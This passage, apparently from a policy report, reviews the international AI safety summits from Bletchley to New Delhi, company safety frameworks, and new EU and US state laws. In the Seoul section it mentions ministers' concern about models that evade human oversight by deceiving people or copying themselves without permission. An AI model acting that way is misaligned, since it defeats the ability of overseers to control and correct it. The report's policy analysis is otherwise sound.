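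By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms others could verify. Neither offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

Outsiders can check little of what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information for its index, and the companies control what they disclose. The institute could not independently verify their claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful, which it called a significant limitation given the high stakes.

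According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. After Bletchley, Greg Clark had worried that governments had no agreed way to act on a dangerous model. In this case the US used its own trade rules rather than the company thresholds promised in Seoul.

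### From voluntary frameworks to law

Several participants at Bletchley suggested that the companies' voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course", according to the UK government. The European Union, California and New York have since provided one.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it agreed to give one to the AI Office. Meta declined to sign, so it has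 to show compliance in another way.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar but shortens the normal 15-day deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a law that adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

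The UK does not appear to have passed a law of this kind. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute each compared companies' frameworks with legal requirements, and neither comparison included a British law.

Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that promises like those made in Seoul prepare the way for law. Companies work out how to keep them, the workable practices become standard in the industry, and legislators can then make those practices compulsory. Courts may also use an industry standard to judge negligence before any such law exists. The American laws fit this account fairly well, since they require the kind of document that leading companies were already publishing. Yoshua Bengio took a similar view in Seoul, telling reporters that the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures",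 according to Tech Monitor.

The opposing view is that promises delay legislation by making the problem look under control. The UK's experience gives this some support. In May 2024 the UK institute was still struggling to get access to unreleased models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the technology department, asked by a journalist when it would push for mandatory commitments, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". But Sunak's government had not planned to legislate even before the summit, so the promises may have helped it justify waiting without being the reason it waited. They clearly did not stop the EU, which was working on its AI Act before Bletchley.

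The stronger objection is that SB 53 holds a company to a framework that the company itself writes. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it also has a reason to make them vaguer.

Measured by the three questions, Objective 3 was met more fully after Bletchley than at the summit itself. The detailed written agreement came six months later, in Seoul. Neither host government set up a body to check whether companies kept to it, so campaigners and researchers tracked compliance until legislators elsewhere acted. The biggest change in companies' conduct was in what they publish. Only one company had a capability scaling policy in October 2023, and 12 had safety frameworks two years later. The summits probably helped by setting deadlines, since Google DeepMind issued its first framework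 four days before Seoul and its second six days before Paris. Over the same period, the leading developers became less willing to promise to stop.

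## Later summits and the benefits of AI: the second and fifth objectives

AI companies made their firmest promises at the Seoul summit, which took place because the UK had arranged hosts for further meetings. Objective 2 was to establish a continuing process of this kind, and Objective 5 was to show that safe AI can do good around the world. The two are hard to separate because governments kept meeting but shifted their attention from the dangers of frontier models to the benefits of AI in general.

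### What Bletchley handed on

By the end of the Bletchley summit, South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to hold the next full meeting a year later. Both took place slightly late, in May 2024 and February 2025.

The participants agreed to return later to eight "more ambitious policies" listed in the UK government's account of the summit. These included putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, setting common safety standards, and requiring proof that a model is safe before release, which would create "gates" for it to pass. Governments might also test models early in training and limit how often a system could fail or surprise people. AI in critical infrastructure might need an infallible off-switch. Participants also discussed election interference, and open-source models, which could be riskier but could also help innovation and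 transparency. The last item was equity, meaning that as many people as possible should benefit from AI and be protected from its harms.

The "roadmap for longer-term action" that the UK promised in September 2023 does not seem to have appeared. Apart from that list, the closest thing to a roadmap was a discussion on the second day about international priorities up to 2028, chaired by the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden. The record of the discussion, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), carries a note that it is not a statement of government policy. In January 2025 a group of researchers convened by Oxford University was still proposing that the summits adopt a multi-year roadmap, which suggests that none existed.

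Objective 5 was to show AI being used for good "globally", and the UK responded mainly by announcing funding. With Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, it launched AI for Development, an £80 million programme to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. Reporting to Parliament a week later, ministers also counted £100 million for AI in the life sciences, £118 million for AI skills and a £32 million philanthropic partnership for UK Biobank, a medical research database. These three sums total £250 million, about three times the funding for the Africa programme, and were mostly investments in Britain.

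### Seoul and the promise on risk thresholds

The name of the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, no longer included the word "safety". Safety became one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a short declaration, with an annex on linking their safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts.

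China did not sign either document, although its officials attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions. Brazil, another party to the Bletchley Declaration, is also missing from both lists. Within seven months, the summits had therefore lost China's signature, which had been the most unusual feature of Bletchley.

The ministers were, however, more specific about severe risk than the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that a model could be dangerous if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

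The ministers planned to identify risk thresholds, the points at which such dangers would become severe without precautions. They would work with companies, academics and civil society, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The UK government was more definite in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announcing that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". Shared thresholds would have given state testers a common standard for judging a model, and governments a basis for the "gates" suggested at Bletchley.

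Most of the work that followed was consultation. The OECD invited public comment by 10 September 2024. Its questions in *Seeking your views* included whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what to require of systems that exceeded them. The OECD also surveyed experts, and researchers presented preliminary results to one of its expert groups in November (OECD, 2025). On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the OECD and the UK's institute brought together developers, regulators and specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries. The agenda in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* cites the Seoul ministers' ambition as one reason for the session.

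Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate a threshold for frontier AI like the one in American aviation rules, which allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. They said there was too little data on past AI incidents and that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses. Others objected that the nuclear industry had also been young when it began to discuss thresholds. How safe is safe enough is also a question of values, which no measurement could settle. The organisers' account, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

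Four days after that session, the governments in Paris issued a statement that does not mention thresholds. The Seoul promise had led to some useful technical discussion, but governments had not agreed on a common threshold.

The Seoul texts contain less on Objective 5. Ministers wanted small firms and universities to have easier access to AI resources and favoured joint research with developing countries, but they specified no funding.

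### Paris and the two refusals

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The final statement gives priority to narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets, and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet". The summit was the first in the series to discuss AI's energy use.

The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but they did not mention weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic danger. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the one to "information integrity".

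The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Six of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul ministers' statement are not on it: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the UK and the US.

The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. US officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the language about inclusivity and diversity, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

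The UK government said it agreed with much of the declaration. It objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the US. An associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute struggled to see what the government disagreed with. The head of AI at Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the refusal undercut Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safety, while a trade body for AI businesses welcomed the chance to stay close to the US.

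The UK had started the summits but did not sign the main text of the third. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, interprets the refusal more generously, as a possible sign that the UK was willing to defend the Bletchley legacy. The summit text does not mention national security, which supports the UK's complaint, and the government renamed its own institute that month to stress security. But nothing in the public record rules out that it also wanted to please Washington.

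The Paris summit raised more money for public benefit than the earlier summits. France, several technology companies and a group of philanthropies set up Current AI, a foundation that funds AI "public goods" such as open datasets and tools. It began with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation among the funders. The foundation's funding is small beside the €109 billion of private investment in French AI that President Macron announced at the same summit.

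### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was far larger. Officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and its exhibition. The programme's seven themes, called "chakras", included science and human capital. India wanted to show AI at work in healthcare, energy and education, particularly in developing countries. It also presented government-backed models trained on Indian data and run on Indian computers as evidence that a country could reduce its dependence on the US and China.

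Eighty-six countries and two international organisations initially endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and more joined later. It had far wider support than any other text in the series. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, so it does not oblige anyone to act on severe risks or fund public benefits.

With three further summits completed, it is possible to see what became of the policies deferred at Bletchley.

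| Policy deferred in 2023 | What later summits did with it |
|---|---|
| Legal footing for voluntary commitments | Ministers in Seoul recognised their role in setting up national frameworks. The laws came from the EU and American states, outside the summits. |
| Proof of safety before release | Ministers in Seoul planned to identify risk thresholds, but governments adopted none. |
| Government tests during training | Companies in Seoul promised to assess risks during training "as appropriate". Governments gained no role. |
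| Limits on failures and surprises | The Seoul and Paris texts contain nothing on this. |
| Safety in deployment, including an off-switch | Ministers in Seoul listed the setting in which a model is used among possible criteria for judging risk. They did not call for an off-switch. |
| Open-source models | The Paris signatories favoured open models and did not discuss their dangers. |
| Election interference | The Paris signatories mentioned information integrity in general terms. |
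| Equity | All three summits took it up, and it was central in Paris and New Delhi. |

Equity, the last of the UK's five objectives, is the only one that became more important with each summit. It also required the least of frontier developers. The policies that would have restricted those developers did not advance after the Seoul summit.

### A more crowded field

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and governments have announced hosts up to 2028. By then the series will have a competitor in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states and held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum in which all member states took part. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy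 AI. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, but the UN has not yet given the Dialogue a mandate to meet after that.

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries develop their own AI. Experts at a private meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. The US has gathered 34 other countries behind a statement in favour of AI-led growth, as part of an initiative on chip and mineral supply chains.

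The UK wanted its process to support other international frameworks, and it does in one respect. Yoshua Bengio, whose scientific review the Bletchley summit commissioned, now co-chairs the UN panel that informs the Dialogue. But governments can now choose to discuss AI in forums whose members already share their priorities, and the US and China are each building such a forum.

### Whether the wider agenda was a correction

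Many governments see the change of subject as an improvement. The Bletchley summit included 28 countries, and more than 100 organisations and experts had criticised its guest list. Its organisers had chosen risks that mattered most to countries with advanced AI industries, but countries without computing power or trained engineers have more immediate concerns. In the consultations before the UN Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Several experts at the private meeting saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence how the world governs AI.

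Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped grade the companies' safety policies in 2023, took the opposite view of Paris. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* he wrote that the organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk rather than just playing it down. Companies and researchers had to present their work on safety in hotels around the city, and discussion of the newly published International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

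He also observed that current harms received little discussion. This weakens the case that Paris corrected Bletchley's faults, since Bletchley's critics had asked for more attention to workers, bias and surveillance, and investment took much of the place that safety had held. New Delhi fits the argument better because it emphasised developing countries, though some complained that it also sidelined civil society.

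The disagreement is partly about whether one meeting can do both jobs. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) thought it could if the organisers split it into two tracks. Their paper, which Bengio co-wrote, came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative just before the Paris summit. The first track, on the governance of advanced AI, would be limited to countries that met set criteria, such as having leading developers within their jurisdiction. The main AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. The second track would cover AI in the public interest and be open to many more countries.

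Velasco and colleagues also wanted a small permanent team to work on every summit, alongside staff appointed by the host. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and countries would bid to host two years ahead. Each host had so far largely started afresh, which made it easy for promises such as the one on thresholds to be dropped between summits. The first hosts had also had expertise in AI safety, which later hosts might lack.

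Eighteen months later, the organisers had adopted little of this. In their update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcomed the growth in participation and the naming of future hosts. But they found that the secretariat was still improvised and that each host still set the agenda, and they again argued for two tracks.

Others would move the work on safety out of the large summits. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment published by the British foreign affairs institute Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, predicted that such a crowded event would not produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommended that smaller expert or regional meetings develop solutions first, and that governments then use the large summits to spread them. Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued for separate channels a year earlier, because he thought that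 a summit covering extreme risks, growth and inclusion together would produce watered-down results on all three, and that the US would accept a narrow process on security more readily than a broad one.

The New Delhi Declaration confirmed Chatham House's prediction. But small meetings have a weakness too. At the threshold session in Paris, the right experts discussed the right problem, but no government was committed to acting on what they said. The Oxford plan would keep political leaders involved, though its first track would revive the complaint about closed meetings. The plan would also need both the US and China, and neither has signed every summit text since Bletchley.

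Objective 2 has been met in its weaker sense. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to meet again, and the summits have continued through changes of government in both London and Washington. There is still no permanent body to carry work from one summit to the next. The early summits prompted companies to publish safety frameworks, but governments did not follow through on the main task they had set for Paris.

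### Money pledged and benefit shown

Progress on Objective 5 is easiest to measure in pledges, which are a poor guide to results. The £80 million for AI for Development and the $400 million for Current AI show how much the funders were prepared to spend, but not whether a clinic, school or farm was better off. In July 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) still gave the amount committed to the foundation as $400 million. That is 16% of its five-year goal after nearly a year and a half.

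The objective also included the causal claim that safe development "will enable" AI to be used for good. Governments have repeated this claim more often than they have tested it. Leaders in Seoul called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", and the Paris signatories wrote that harnessing AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", but neither group gave an example. To demonstrate the claim, governments would have to identify a benefit that people received because somebody had made a model safer.

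Some later events are at least consistent with the claim. In 2025 several developers could not show that certain models were harmless but released them with added safeguards, which may have made the models available sooner. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that people can lose access when security concerns are unresolved. According to Tanner and colleagues, many countries in the American supply-chain initiative wanted reassurance afterwards that they would keep their access to US frontier models. But nobody appears to have measured what people gained from the safeguards or lost through the suspension.

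Governments put their hopes for AI's benefits in writing at every stage and set up some programmes to pursue them, but there is little evidence that these efforts changed conduct or people's lives. The public has not been persuaded of the benefits. Experts at the July 2026 meeting noted that attitudes to AI were negative across Western countries and that job losses were the main worry. Some saw little sustained effort to make the case that AI would improve people's lives.
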